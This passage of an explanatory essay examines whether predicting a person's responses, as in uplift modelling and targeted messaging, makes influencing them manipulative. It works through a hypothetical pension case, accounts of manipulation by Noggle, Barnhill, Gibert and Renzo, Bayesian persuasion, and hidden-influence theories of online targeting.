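# Does accurate prediction of a person make influencing them manipulative?

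## What manipulation is, and what it is to predict someone's response

Manipulation is influence that works against the reasoning of the person being influenced, and that is neither honest persuasion nor coercion. Common examples are flattery, guilt trips and gaslighting. Philosophers disagree about how manipulation works against reasoning, and until recently few of them studied everyday manipulation for its own sake. It came up mostly in medical ethics, because a patient's consent seems invalid if her doctor manipulated her into giving it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) traces much of the newer interest to worries about online influence.

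Online influence often relies on predicting how people will respond. A company with enough data about a customer can estimate how she would respond to each of several messages, then send the one most likely to work. Does an accurate prediction turn persuasion into manipulation, or does that depend entirely on how the company uses the prediction?

In this report, an influencer is anyone or anything that tries to change what a person thinks or does, and the target is that person. A predictive model of the target is anything that forecasts how she will respond to different things said or done to her, such as a friend's hunch or a trained system.

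### Mara's pension

In a hypothetical case, a firm wants Mara to move her pension into a fund it runs. It has an accurate predictive model of her, and it can send her one of three messages or leave her alone.

| What the firm sends | Probability that Mara moves | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.30 | |
| A fair comparison of fees | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| The same comparison, built on an example from her own life | 0.55 | 0.25 |
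| A countdown offer, late on a bad night | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Uplift is the probability that the target acts if she gets a message, minus the probability that she acts without it:

uplift = P(moves | message) − P(moves | no message)

Mara had a 0.30 chance of moving anyway, so the fair comparison raises her chance by 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10, and the countdown raises it by 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50. The table doesn't show why a message works. An uplift of 0.25 could come from making the fees clearer or from frightening her.

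The personal example and the timing of the countdown are both tailoring, or changing the message to suit the person. A firm can instead keep the message fixed and choose who receives it. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, make roughly this distinction for online advertising. They think most of the industry's effort goes into matching people with products and rather little into rewording the pitch, which would make the tailoring Mara's firm does the less common practice.

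### Forecasting conduct and forecasting response

The figure of 0.30 is a forecast of what Mara will do. The other three are forecasts of how she would respond to something the firm might do to her. These two kinds of forecast are easy to confuse, and a firm that confuses them can contact the wrong customers. Suppose another customer, Tom, will move with probability 0.90 if he hears nothing and 0.92 if he gets the fee comparison. A firm that starts with the people most likely to move will write to Tom before Mara, raising his probability of moving by 0.02 when it could have raised hers by 0.10. *From Prediction to Incrementality* (2026) makes the same criticism of large advertising systems, which typically rank users by how likely they are to respond. That ranking may differ from a ranking by how much an advertisement would change what each user does.

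Marketers sort people into four groups by how they respond to a given message. *Adapting Neural Networks for Uplift Models* (2020) defines the groups for a sales call. A persuadable buys only if she gets the call, a sure thing buys either way, and a lost cause buys in neither case. A "do not disturb" buys only if she doesn't get the call. This last group also appears in practice. In the insurance data of *Qini-based Uplift Regression* (2019), the fifth of clients whom the model marked as persuadable showed an observed uplift of 5.94%, while the fifth it marked as better left alone showed −6.02%.

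Nobody can observe which group Mara is in. As Zhang, Li and Liu (2020) explain in *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling*, each person has two potential outcomes, one with the message and one without, and an observer sees only one of them. A model can instead estimate the average difference between the two among people who share her recorded features, ideally from an experiment that assigned the message at random. In practice, Mara's 0.40 means that about 40 in 100 people like her move after reading the comparison.

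Uplift is the share of persuadables minus the share of people whom the message puts off, so the same uplift can come from different mixes of the two. Out of 100 people like Mara, 30 move unprompted and 40 move with the comparison. The comparison may have persuaded 10 and put off nobody, or it could equally have persuaded 15 and put off 5. There is less doubt about the countdown, because only 20 in 100 stay where they are after receiving it. It can therefore have put off at most 20, which means that between 50 and 70 move solely because the firm sent it.

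A large field experiment shows how much predicting what people will do can differ from predicting how they will respond to a nudge. In *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023) analysed texts and emails reminding more than 53,000 New York college students to renew their financial aid applications. The messages, which aimed to trigger loss aversion, plan-making and commitment, raised on-time filing from 37% to 43% in 2017 and from 38% to 50% in 2018. The researchers then asked whom a college should contact if it could not contact everyone. Choosing the students least likely to file did very poorly, even though they seem to need the most help. The best policy put students with middling chances of filing first, and contacting half the students this way achieved about 75% of the benefit of contacting them all.

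One of the simpler models in that study may explain why. It assumes that a reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same factor. If that factor were two, for illustration, a 5% chance of filing would rise to about 10%, a 50% chance to 67%, and a 95% chance to 97%. The increase would be largest for students in the middle.

*The Amenability Framework* (Fernández-Loría and Loría, 2025) shows, however, that a plain forecast of behaviour can sometimes rank people by their response better than a direct estimate of the response does. An advertising campaign may change the conduct of only 200 or 300 people in every 100,000, so direct estimates of who responded are mostly noise. If the same interest in a product makes people both likely to buy it and open to advertisements for it, then the people most likely to buy, apart from those already fully committed, may also be the easiest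 to influence. The paper's advertising data support this. Forecasts of conduct can therefore help an influencer choose the audience, but not the message. Knowing that Mara moves with probability 0.30 if nobody contacts her does not help the firm decide between the fee comparison and the countdown. For that it needs a forecast of what she would do after each message, which is what "predicting a person" means in the rest of this report.

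### Persuasion, coercion and manipulation

The fair comparison of fees is persuasion because it gives Mara reasons and leaves her to weigh them. If the firm had threatened to freeze her savings unless she moved, that would have been coercion, which works by making the alternatives unacceptable. The countdown is neither, but that alone doesn't make it manipulation, because plenty of innocent influence is also neither, such as wearing a good suit to an interview. In *Online manipulation*, Jongepier and Klenk (2022) call distinguishing manipulation from other influence the demarcation problem, and they point out that defining it as "influence that is not coercive" hardly begins to solve the problem.

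Writers on AI also define manipulation in different ways. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), experts often define it as influence without the target's full awareness or understanding. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) emphasizes deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and autonomy. If Mara sees exactly what the countdown is doing to her and gives in anyway, the first definition may not cover her. Philosophical accounts fall roughly into three groups.

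One family of definitions says that manipulation bypasses reason. The textbook example is subliminal advertising as popularly imagined, where a flashed message makes people buy a drink without deliberating. (A closely related definition says that manipulation is covert influence, which the target does not notice and could not easily notice.) The definition is hard to apply because "bypasses" can be read strictly or loosely. Read literally, it excludes nearly everything that people call manipulation, since the victim of a guilt trip is usually thinking hard. Mara is also thinking on her bad night, when she reads the offer and worries about the deadline. A loose reading covers far too much. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) gives the example of testimony: people believe most of what others tell them without consciously deliberating, even though nobody has manipulated them.

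Others treat manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator gets the target to adopt a faulty mental state, such as a false belief, an emotion that doesn't fit the situation, or a habit of attending to the wrong thing. Shakespeare's Iago is the favourite example because he induces all of these in Othello. On this account, the firm manipulated Mara if it invented her deadline. If the deadline is real, the firm manipulated her only if it led her to give the urgency more weight than it deserved. The trickery account doesn't easily explain open nagging and peer pressure. Most people would call it manipulative for a teenager to ask for a phone forty times, even though the teenager has deceived nobody.

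A third family of accounts treats manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, such as nagging. In 1986, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King described a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if the patient refuses a drug. The patient is not convinced and could say no, but takes the drug to keep the doctor's goodwill. This account fits the pressure of a ticking clock rather well, but it does not fit Iago, who puts very little pressure on Othello. Most writers who discuss pressure claim only that it is one form of manipulation among others.

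Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery or pressure, but this doesn't explain what the two have in common, and others doubt that any definition will cover every case. Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper* draws a fine distinction between two uses of the smell of cookies. She thinks someone selling a house manipulates buyers if he bakes cookies before a viewing so that the smell will make them keener to buy. In her view, a baker doesn't manipulate passers-by if he puts fresh cookies in an open window so that the smell will draw them in. She proposes that a manipulator makes someone succumb to a weakness, meaning a disposition that tends to make that person respond badly in ways that typically aren't in their interest. Letting the smell affect an offer on a house is such a weakness, but wanting a cookie after smelling one at a bakery isn't.

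Barnhill also notes that manipulation can be fine-tuned or blunt. In one of her fictional cases, Dick Cheney gets his way by playing on George W. Bush's image of himself as someone who makes tough decisions, which requires knowing Bush. The cookies are a blunt case because they work on nearly anyone. So an influencer can manipulate a person without predicting how she in particular will respond.

### Nudges

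Much of the recent debate about manipulation grew out of nudges. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein introduced the term in their book *Nudge* (2008) for any feature of how a choice is presented that changes behaviour "in a predictable way without forbidding any option" and without significantly changing economic incentives. For example, a cafeteria manager might put the fruit at eye level. A surgeon might say that 90% of patients survive an operation, because more patients agree to it than when they are told that 10% die. Mara's countdown would also be a nudge, provided that the offer carries no significant bonus.

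The dispute began because many nudges seem to work through quirks of judgment. *Rethinking nudge* (Mongin and Cozic, 2018) distinguishes interfering very lightly with a choice from using a failure of rationality as an instrument, and argues that neither implies the other. The charge of manipulation fits the second much better. *Nudge and the Manipulation of Choice* (Hansen and Jespersen, 2013) reports Thaler and Sunstein's reply to objectors, which is that their objection fails because something has to be at eye level, so the setting always influences people. Sunstein adds in *Misconceptions about nudges* that nudges preserve freedom of choice, and with it people's capacity to act for themselves.

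The fact that some influence is unavoidable does not by itself justify deliberate influence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a packed subway train, where passengers will inevitably bump into each other, but no one is thereby permitted to bump a rival for a job out through the closing doors. A nudged person is also not necessarily reasoning badly. Parmer (2023), in *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, argues that many of the rules of thumb that nudges trigger are good rules. He concludes that a designer can count on people to reason well and still steer them towards the designer's own ends.

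The original definition included the word "predictable", but it meant predictions about people in general. The cafeteria manager knows that customers tend to take what is in front of them and knows nothing about any particular customer, whereas the firm has four numbers about Mara.

### Calling it manipulation and calling it wrong

Whether an influence is manipulation and whether it is wrong are separate questions, though ordinary speech conflates them. The philosopher Allen Wood argues that the word "manipulative" should not imply wrongdoing by definition. If it just meant "wrongly influencing", then calling the countdown manipulative could not explain what was wrong with it. He also gives an example in which manipulation looks admirable, where a politician silences a heckler by handling him skilfully instead of having security throw him out.

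Few philosophers think that manipulation is always wrong on balance. An interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where the bomb is has probably done the right thing. Philosophers disagree about whether the manipulation still counts against what he did. If manipulation is wrong *pro tanto*, it always counts against an act, even when saving lives outweighs it, and the interrogator should have used an honest method if one was available. If it is wrong only *prima facie*, there is a presumption against it that some situations cancel, and if his situation is one of them, he has nothing to regret. Marcia Baron combines the two views, holding that the presumption sometimes lapses, as with bluffs in a game, and that where it doesn't, other considerations may still outweigh the wrong.

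Harm to the target is not the whole explanation either. Suppose Mara's current fund is shrinking her savings and the move would benefit her. Many people would still object to the countdown, and their objection couldn't be that it left her worse off.

"Exploit" also has two senses, and writers on manipulation switch between them without saying so. Here, a vulnerability is a feature of a person or her situation through which others can influence her without giving her good reason. Exploiting a weakness is using a vulnerability to get a result, which need not be unfair, while exploiting a person is taking unfair advantage of her. In Barnhill's example, a nurse flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. She uses a weakness of his, but it would be odd to say that she took unfair advantage of him. Benn and Lazar describe the reverse case, in which a collector buys a masterpiece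 for next to nothing from an owner who has no idea what it is. The owner may reason perfectly well from what he knows, but the collector exploits him through superior knowledge alone.

The countdown plainly exploits a weakness, Mara's state on a bad night. It is harder to say whether the firm also exploits Mara. That depends partly on the terms of the fund and partly on whether it is unfair for the firm to know all four probabilities when Mara knows none.

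Four answers to the question about prediction are worth taking seriously:

- A forecast is only knowledge, so the firm does nothing to Mara by having one, and it manipulates her only if the message it then sends would be manipulative anyway.
- Prediction matters morally because it finds weaknesses that Mara may not know she has, and lets the firm use them without her noticing.
- The fault is in how the firm chooses: it manipulates Mara if it picks its words because they will work, without caring whether they show her any real reason to move.
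- Someone who can foresee Mara's response to every available message, and is free to choose among them, has a kind of control over what she does, and that control is objectionable even if each message is honest.

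## The view that prediction is only knowledge and manipulates no one

If a forecast is only knowledge, the firm's four probabilities don't affect Mara while they stay in its files. She may have grounds to object to a message the firm sends her, or to how it got its data, but not to the accuracy of its predictions. There are good reasons to hold this view. People who are honest with each other predict each other all the time, and some well-known philosophers concluded that people lose nothing by being predictable.

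### Predictable people and free people

Immanuel Kant imagined, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), an observer with complete insight into a person's way of thinking, who knew her every motive and every outside circumstance that would affect her. He wrote that this observer could calculate her future conduct as certainly as an eclipse, and that her conduct would still be free. His explanation depends on his wider metaphysics, in which a person's actions belong to the causal order of nature as far as anyone can observe them, but the person as she is in herself stands outside that order. Many philosophers reject this metaphysics, so Kant's remark isn't enough on its own to establish the view.

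David Hume had reached a similar conclusion with less metaphysics in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that motives lead to actions about as regularly as causes lead to effects elsewhere in nature, and that everybody relies on this, whatever they say about free will. One of his examples is a prisoner with no money or influence, who would rather try to break through the stone and iron of his cell than try to persuade his jailer. The prisoner has predicted how the jailer would respond to pleading, and predicting it does nothing to the jailer. Hume also thought that praise and blame depend on this regularity, because an action reflects on a person only if it comes from something lasting in their character. On this view, Mara's sister compliments her by being certain that she would never cheat a client.

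Prediction can be a way of taking someone's reasoning seriously. In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that one can predict what a thing will do from its physics, from its design, or by treating it as a rational agent. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at the hour she set is predicting from its design. Dennett called the third method taking the intentional stance. The predictor works out what the agent ought to believe and want, given its situation, and expects it to do what makes sense given those beliefs and wants. People nearly always predict each other this way. If a friend expects Mara to move her pension once she sees that another fund charges half as much, the friend is assuming that Mara cares about money and can compare the fees.

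Good teachers and doctors predict how people will respond and choose their words accordingly. A teacher who has taught fractions for twenty years knows which explanation will confuse a particular pupil and which will make sense to him. A doctor may know that one patient will stop listening if she opens with statistics, and that another will trust only statistics. If they then say something true in a way the listener can follow, it would be bizarre to accuse them of manipulation, or to think they would be more honest if they knew their pupils and patients less well.

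So accurate prediction is compatible with freedom and with honest persuasion, but this doesn't show that influence based on prediction is never manipulative. Kant's observer only watches, like an astronomer predicting an eclipse, whereas the firm uses its forecasts to decide what to do to Mara next. (The literature on free will contains far more extreme cases, in which a schemer arranges someone's whole psychology so that she will choose as he wants, but these support a separate complaint about control.) Dennett's argument is also limited, because a model can predict Mara's behavior without assuming that she is rational. A system trained on past customers could predict that people like her will give in to countdowns after midnight, much as an engineer predicts how a machine will fail.

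Defenders of the view can accept all of this, because they claim only that a forecast never makes an honest message manipulative.

### One message, with and without a forecast

Suppose that in one case an adviser called Ana sends Mara the fair comparison of fees, and in another an adviser called Ben sends it. Both believe the comparison is true, think fees are what Mara should consider, and hope she will move. The only difference is that Ana used a predictive model to estimate how much the comparison would raise Mara's chance of moving, while Ben guessed that it might help.

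Ben is doing what an honest adviser does, so he isn't manipulating Mara. Mara reads the same page whichever of them sends it, and it affects her in the same way. If Ana is manipulating her, then, it can only be because of what Ana knows. Defenders of the view find this absurd, since it would mean that Ben becomes a manipulator once he has enough experience to guess as well as Ana's model.

Someone who thinks that Ana's knowledge matters will deny that the conclusion is absurd, so this matched pair isn't a proof. But some of the most influential definitions of manipulation support the argument. Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, compares a manipulator to someone operating another person's psychological levers, which are her beliefs, desires and emotions. Each lever has an ideal setting. Her beliefs should be true, her emotions should be fitting, she should attend to what is relevant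 to the matter at hand, and her desires should conform to what she thinks she has most reason to do. To manipulate her is to try to move a lever away from its ideal setting.

Noggle calls it counselling when someone tries to move a lever towards its ideal setting, even with a technique that a manipulator might use. Suppose someone describes starving children in vivid detail so that a listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. This works on the listener's emotions, but Noggle doesn't count it as manipulation. By the same standard, Ana and Ben are both counselling Mara, however well they foresaw the result, because they are both drawing her attention to something true and relevant.

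Barnhill, who accepts most of Noggle's account, gives the opposite comparison in her fictional cases about George W. Bush, where the forecasts match and the messages differ. In one, Cheney plays on Bush's self-image to get him to approve torture and wiretapping. In another, the political adviser Karl Rove seeks approval for the same policies by telling Bush that decisions that look tough will make him more popular and get him re-elected, which Rove sincerely believes. Both men correctly predict how Bush will respond, but Barnhill counts only Cheney as a manipulator.

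Noggle and Barnhill could disagree about whether Rove manipulates Bush. If Rove thinks a president ought to decide about torture on the merits, then on Noggle's account he manipulates Bush by moving him away from that ideal. Under Barnhill's condition about the target's own interest, Rove does not manipulate Bush, because he appeals to Bush's interest in keeping his job. Neither would decide the case by how accurately Rove had predicted Bush.

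In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Noggle puts the idea more generally. According to his mistake account, manipulation, whether by trickery or pressure, is influence that works by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty mental state, and pressure induces *akrasia*, which means acting against one's better judgment. For example, a parent who is sure that she shouldn't buy her son a phone buys it anyway to end the nagging. On this account, neither Ana nor Ben is manipulated, because a fair comparison of fees induces neither kind of mistake. The countdown induces *akrasia* if Mara gives in while thinking that she ought to sleep on it, but it would do so just as much if the firm had sent countdowns to everybody and never built a model.

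Noggle acknowledges in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on manipulation that not all pressure obviously works through akrasia. The patient who took a drug to keep his doctor's goodwill may have sensibly decided that the goodwill was worth taking the drug for. This is a difficulty for the mistake account, but it doesn't affect Ana's case, because she isn't pressuring anyone.

In 1996, Noggle held that whether influence is manipulative depends on the influencer's ideals for the person being influenced. He wanted manipulating to be like lying, which depends on what the speaker believes, not on what is true, and he wanted people to be able to tell when they were doing it. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, shows how much this could excuse. His character Egon sincerely thinks that other people are in their ideal state whenever they serve his interests.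 Egon deceives people and plays on their emotions, but he never moves them away from what he considers their ideal, so on Werner's reading of the 1996 account he can never manipulate anyone. By the same reasoning, a sales manager who sincerely believed that every customer's ideal state was to own his fund would not be manipulating customers with the countdown.

Werner concludes that Noggle's account must take into account whether the influencer's beliefs about the target's ideal are valid. Other philosophers, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard for what counts as a faulty state. An objective standard would classify Egon as manipulative, but it wouldn't change the verdict on Ana and Ben, because the comparison of fees is true and relevant. That verdict therefore doesn't depend on the weakest part of Noggle's theory.

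A footnote in Noggle's 1996 paper contains a harder case. Two people at a dinner both hope to win over a third. One is a chemist who tends to drone on about his work, which annoys the third person. His rival mentions a new finding that bears on his research, knowing that it will get him talking about his work. The remark is true and useful, and the chemist may well be grateful for it. Noggle still counts it as manipulation, because the rival meant to distract him from what she believed mattered to him that evening.

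The rival is manipulating the chemist because of what she is trying to do to him, not because she can predict his response. Suppose another guest also knows that the chemist will drone on if he hears about the finding, but tells him anyway because the chemist is lecturing on the subject in the morning and needs to know. That guest makes the same prediction as the rival and isn't manipulating anybody. The rival did need the forecast, since someone who mentioned the finding with no idea of what would follow would just be making conversation. But she needed it in the way that a burglar needs to know when a family is on holiday, which plenty of people know without intending to rob the house.

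The view is plausible if it means only that a forecast never makes an influence manipulative by itself. But forecasts do affect how much manipulation there is, because nobody could attempt some kinds of manipulation without one.

The matched pair also leaves out a common use of predictive models, choosing the message. Ana chose the fee comparison herself. If she had used her model to pick the message most likely to work from a hundred options and sent it without reading it, her case might differ from Ben's under accounts based on the influencer's attitude, even though Mara would have received the same page.

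### Whether manipulation is a wrong of its own

Sophie Gibert's paper *The Wrong of Wrongful Manipulation* (2023) would make prediction matter even less. Gibert defends what she calls the Reductive View, on which manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, and the fact that it is manipulation adds nothing to the wrong. Philosophers often explain the wrong instead by what manipulation does to the target's reasoning. Some of her examples come from negotiations and games, where people manipulate each other and seem to do nothing wrong. In a summary on Soziopolis, a German social-science website, she accepts that people have rights against interference, which philosophers sometimes call autonomy rights, but denies that these rights protect autonomous action as such.

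On the Reductive View, complaints about the firm's predictions are really complaints about something else, such as how it got its data or whether it told the truth. If the firm bought Mara's medical records to find out when she sleeps badly, it arguably infringed her privacy before it sent her anything. If it invented the deadline, it lied to her. But if it got its data fairly and the deadline is real, anyone who thinks it wronged her has to name the right it infringed.

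That could be difficult, and it is open to dispute whether the difficulty counts against Mara's complaint or against Gibert's theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that Gibert has to find an infringed right in every clearly wrongful case, and that there should be independent grounds for believing the right exists. Without such grounds, she could explain any case by inventing a right to fit it, such as a right not to receive countdowns at midnight.

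Massimo Renzo, who has criticised Gibert's view, thinks manipulation is a distinct kind of wrong. On his account, a manipulator deliberately interferes with someone's efforts to respond to her reasons, so that she either fails to do what she has reason to do or does it for the wrong reason. He uses her judgment for his own ends, without having to disable it, and Renzo considers this a special form of using a person as a means. If the countdown gets Mara to move because of a deadline that shouldn't have mattered, she is wronged in this way even if the fund is good for her and none of her other rights are infringed.

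Noggle's own, simpler explanation is that manipulation is bad because mistakes are bad. But people often experience manipulation as a violation, and the encyclopedia entry acknowledges that the badness of a mistake may not account for that. Renzo's theory does better here because it explains why Mara might resent the countdown more than she would resent misreading a table of fees by herself.

Shlomo Cohen's view is closer to Gibert's. In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, he argues that manipulation isn't even *pro tanto* wrong, because no wrong-making feature, such as deception or disrespect for autonomy, is present in every case. He emphasizes how much good it does by easing social interaction, for instance when someone uses a little non-rational influence to calm another person's insecurities so that the two can talk.

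Cohen's definition of manipulation, unlike Noggle's, leaves some room for prediction to matter. He thinks that no set of conditions picks out every case, and that an influence is more or less manipulative depending on how many of the typical features it has and how strongly it has them. One of these features is that the influence works by getting into the target's head. With her model, Ana arguably got further into Mara's head than Ben did, so Cohen might rate her influence as slightly more manipulative. This would be only a mild criticism, since he also thinks that manipulation isn't typically bad.

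Renzo's description of the manipulator raises a more serious problem for the view. If manipulators use people's capacity to reason, perhaps someone could use even a person who reasons perfectly and knows everything about the method.

### A judge who reasons perfectly

The economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow give such a case in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011). A prosecutor wants a judge to convict, whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants to reach the right verdict, and she convicts if the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty, so without evidence she acquits everyone. The prosecutor can choose which test to run, such as a particular forensic analysis, but he must publicly commit to it beforehand and report the result honestly.

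Suppose he picks a test that always flags a guilty defendant and flags an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge knows both figures. When the test flags someone, she works out the probability of guilt by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence:

P(guilty | flagged) = (0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3/7) = 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5

Out of 100 defendants, the test flags all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. A flagged defendant is therefore as likely to be guilty as innocent, which just meets the judge's standard, so she convicts all 60 while knowing that only 30 of the 100 are guilty. No test could get the prosecutor more convictions, because at least half of the people the judge convicts must be guilty.

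The prosecutor succeeds because he knows how the judge will respond. If her threshold is really 0.6, the same flag still brings her only to 0.5, and she convicts nobody. A prosecutor who knew about the higher threshold would pick a test that flags fewer innocent people. If *q* is the probability that it flags an innocent defendant, he needs

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7*q*) = 0.6

which gives *q* = 2/7. That test flags 20 innocent people along with the 30 guilty ones, the probability of guilt after a flag is 30/50 = 0.6, and the judge convicts 50% of defendants instead of none.

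| Test (per 100 defendants) | Convictions, threshold 0.5 | Convictions, threshold 0.6 | Correct verdicts, threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Flags 3/7 of the innocent | 60 | 0 | 70 |
| Flags 2/7 of the innocent | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Flags none of the innocent | 30 | 30 | 100 |

A judge with a threshold of 0.5 gains nothing from the test that the prosecutor designed for her. Without it, she acquits everyone and gets 70 verdicts right. With it, she still gets 70 right, but she convicts 30 innocent people instead of freeing 30 guilty ones, and her threshold implies that she considers these errors equally bad. When the test flags someone, convicting looks no better or worse to her than acquitting. The stricter judge gains nothing from the test designed for her either. Her threshold of 0.6 means that she considers a wrongful conviction one and a half times as bad as a wrongful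 acquittal, so the 20 wrongful convictions are as bad as the 30 wrongful acquittals they replace.

There is a good case that the prosecutor has not manipulated her. She knows what the test is, who chose it and why, and how often it flags innocent people. She believes nothing false, applies her own standard correctly, and would reach the same verdict if she thought about it for a week. The mistake account gives no grounds for objection, since every verdict is reasonable on the evidence she has. Renzo's account seems to imply the same, at least if the reasons that count are the ones available to her. This all depends on the prosecutor's commitment. If he could repeat the test in private until it flagged someone and report only the flag, he would be deceiving her.

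The prosecutor arguably manipulated the judge by depriving her of better evidence. Suppose he could have chosen a test that flagged only guilty people, but chose a worse one because it would produce more convictions. Accounts based on the influencer's attitude may condemn him for that alone. Noggle's 1996 account also covers people who deliberately leave out relevant information, such as a charity that doesn't mention how much of each donation goes to salaries. The prosecutor leaves nothing out of his report, but he makes sure that the most useful evidence never exists.

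Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the comparison. On Noggle's account, as Werner restates it, a manipulator intentionally influences someone so that her attitudes conform less closely to the ideal than they otherwise would. The judge's beliefs are closer to the truth than they would be with no test, because she can now be certain that 40 of the defendants are innocent, but they are much further from it than they would be with a perfect test. The definition doesn't specify which comparison is right.

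The comparison with a perfect test seems natural in a courtroom because a prosecutor is supposed to seek justice, not just convictions. A company probably owes Mara less than a prosecutor owes a court when it designs a public rating scheme for its own funds and sets the pass mark at the lowest level she will trust. If that difference explains why the prosecutor's conduct seems worse, then the wrong is mostly his breach of duty and the imprisonment of 30 innocent people. Gibert would expect this sort of explanation, and it doesn't require the prosecutor to have manipulated the judge. "No" therefore seems the better answer, though only narrowly.

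Even so, the judge has some reason to mind how well the prosecutor knows her. Suppose her threshold is 0.5, but he thinks it is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.6. The test that flags 3/7 of the innocent would get him 60 convictions if her threshold is 0.5 and none if it is 0.6, an average of 30, while the test that flags 2/7 gets him 50 either way. He will therefore use the 2/7 test, and the judge will give 80 correct verdicts in every hundred. If he then finds out that her threshold is exactly 0.5, he will switch tests and she will be back to 70. His better forecast has made her verdicts less accurate, although he has told her no lies and she has reasoned without error.

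## Prediction as a way to find and use hidden weaknesses

The judge knew what the prosecutor was doing, but Mara doesn't know that the firm has a model of her. When the countdown offer reaches her late on a bad night, she has no reason to suspect that the firm was waiting for a night like this one. Many writers on online influence think the real danger of prediction is that a model can find weaknesses people may not know they have, which an influencer can then use without anyone noticing.

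### Manipulation as hidden influence

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting and exploiting her vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. An influence is covert if she isn't aware of it and couldn't easily notice it even if she tried to work out what was affecting her.

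They argue that hidden influence undermines a person's authorship of her decisions. If Mara knows that somebody wants her to do something, she can weigh that with the other facts, and perhaps discount it. If she doesn't know, she is following someone else's plan while she thinks she is making up her own mind. Their longer article from the same year, *Online Manipulation: Hidden Influences in a Digital World*, gives the example of a martini lover who ought not to drink. In one version, her friends openly parade martinis in front of her until she has one. In another, her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them, and she stays sober. Susser and colleagues think that only the friends who posted the articles manipulated her. Noggle's 1996 account suggests the opposite, because the martinis draw her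 away from what she has most reason to want and the articles draw her towards it.

Nobody knows everything that affects her choices, so the account needs some limit on what counts as hidden. Sunstein pressed this point by asking whether a government that puts graphic health warnings on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology that makes them effective. Susser and colleagues answer that people rely on assumptions that are usually right. A smoker can guess that health officials want to put her off smoking, and roughly how a picture of a diseased lung might do it. But if the alcohol industry had bribed the officials to drive people from cigarettes to drink, the same picture would be a hidden influence. By this standard, the countdown is covert if what Mara would naturally assume about it is false. She would probably assume that every customer got it at the same time.

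Some vulnerabilities are common to nearly everyone, such as the tendency to judge a price against the first number they see. Others come from a person's position in society, such as being poor, or from her own history and habits. A television advertisement has to rely mostly on weaknesses that its viewers share, whereas someone trying to influence Mara online can look for weaknesses particular to her. The different kinds of vulnerability can compound each other. Susser and colleagues point out that heavier surveillance of many communities of color in America leaves more data about residents' individual weaknesses.

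The longer article adds that, strictly speaking, the only necessary condition for manipulation is that the influence is hidden. Influencers usually keep their influence hidden by exploiting vulnerabilities, and close targeting makes a practice more worrying. A forecast matters because it makes hidden influence easier to achieve and more likely to succeed.

Susser and colleagues also hold that a firm can manipulate someone who would have done the same thing anyway, because it has still interfered with how she decides. Uplift therefore doesn't measure how many people a message manipulates. Of 100 people like Mara, 80 move after the countdown, and between 10 and 30 of those 80 would have moved unprompted. On this account, the firm may have manipulated those 10 to 30 people too, although it gained nothing from doing so.

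### Finding each person's weaknesses

The legal scholars Jon Hanson and Douglas Kysar had used the term "market manipulation" to describe how firms exploit consumers' biases. Calo (2014) argued in *Digital Market Manipulation* that their theory needed updating, because firms now study consumers closely, personalize what each of them sees, and can approach them at any time. Calo wrote that firms will increasingly be able to "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born", since these practices let them uncover a particular person's weaknesses and even trigger them.

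Calo describes disclosure ratcheting, in which a firm nudges people into revealing more about themselves than they meant to, then uses what they reveal to improve its next nudges. Another technique, which Calo calls means-based targeting, is to test different ways of presenting an advertisement and fit the presentation to the person. Mara's firm might show a countdown to a random half of its customers and discover that it works best on those who check their balance repeatedly after midnight. Nobody at the firm would need to know why, and Mara may never have noticed the pattern in herself.

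Calo was most concerned about cases where the firm's interests diverge from the consumer's. If the new fund were better for Mara, his objection would be much weaker. Susser and colleagues would still object, because they think the deeper harm is to her autonomy rather than her savings.

Yeung (2017), in *‘Hypernudge’*, uses the term for a nudge that continually readjusts the setting in which a person chooses. A speed hump is a fixed nudge, so it slows ambulances along with everyone else. Google Maps tracks the car and the traffic, and works out a new route if the driver ignores a suggested turn. A hypernudge responds to the target's behaviour and to changes around her, gives the designer data about her that can be reused, and takes account of trends among all its users, who can number in the millions.

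Google Maps is a slightly awkward example for a critic because its influence is very welcome. The driver picked the destination, asked for directions and can see them change. Continual readjustment is more troubling when the designer picks the goal, as when Mara ignores a countdown on Monday and gets a message on Thursday about how many of her colleagues have already moved.

### What happened in three well-known cases

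Susser and colleagues test their account on three cases that made the news in 2017 and 2018. When they wrote in 2019, the evidence was much better for some cases than for others.

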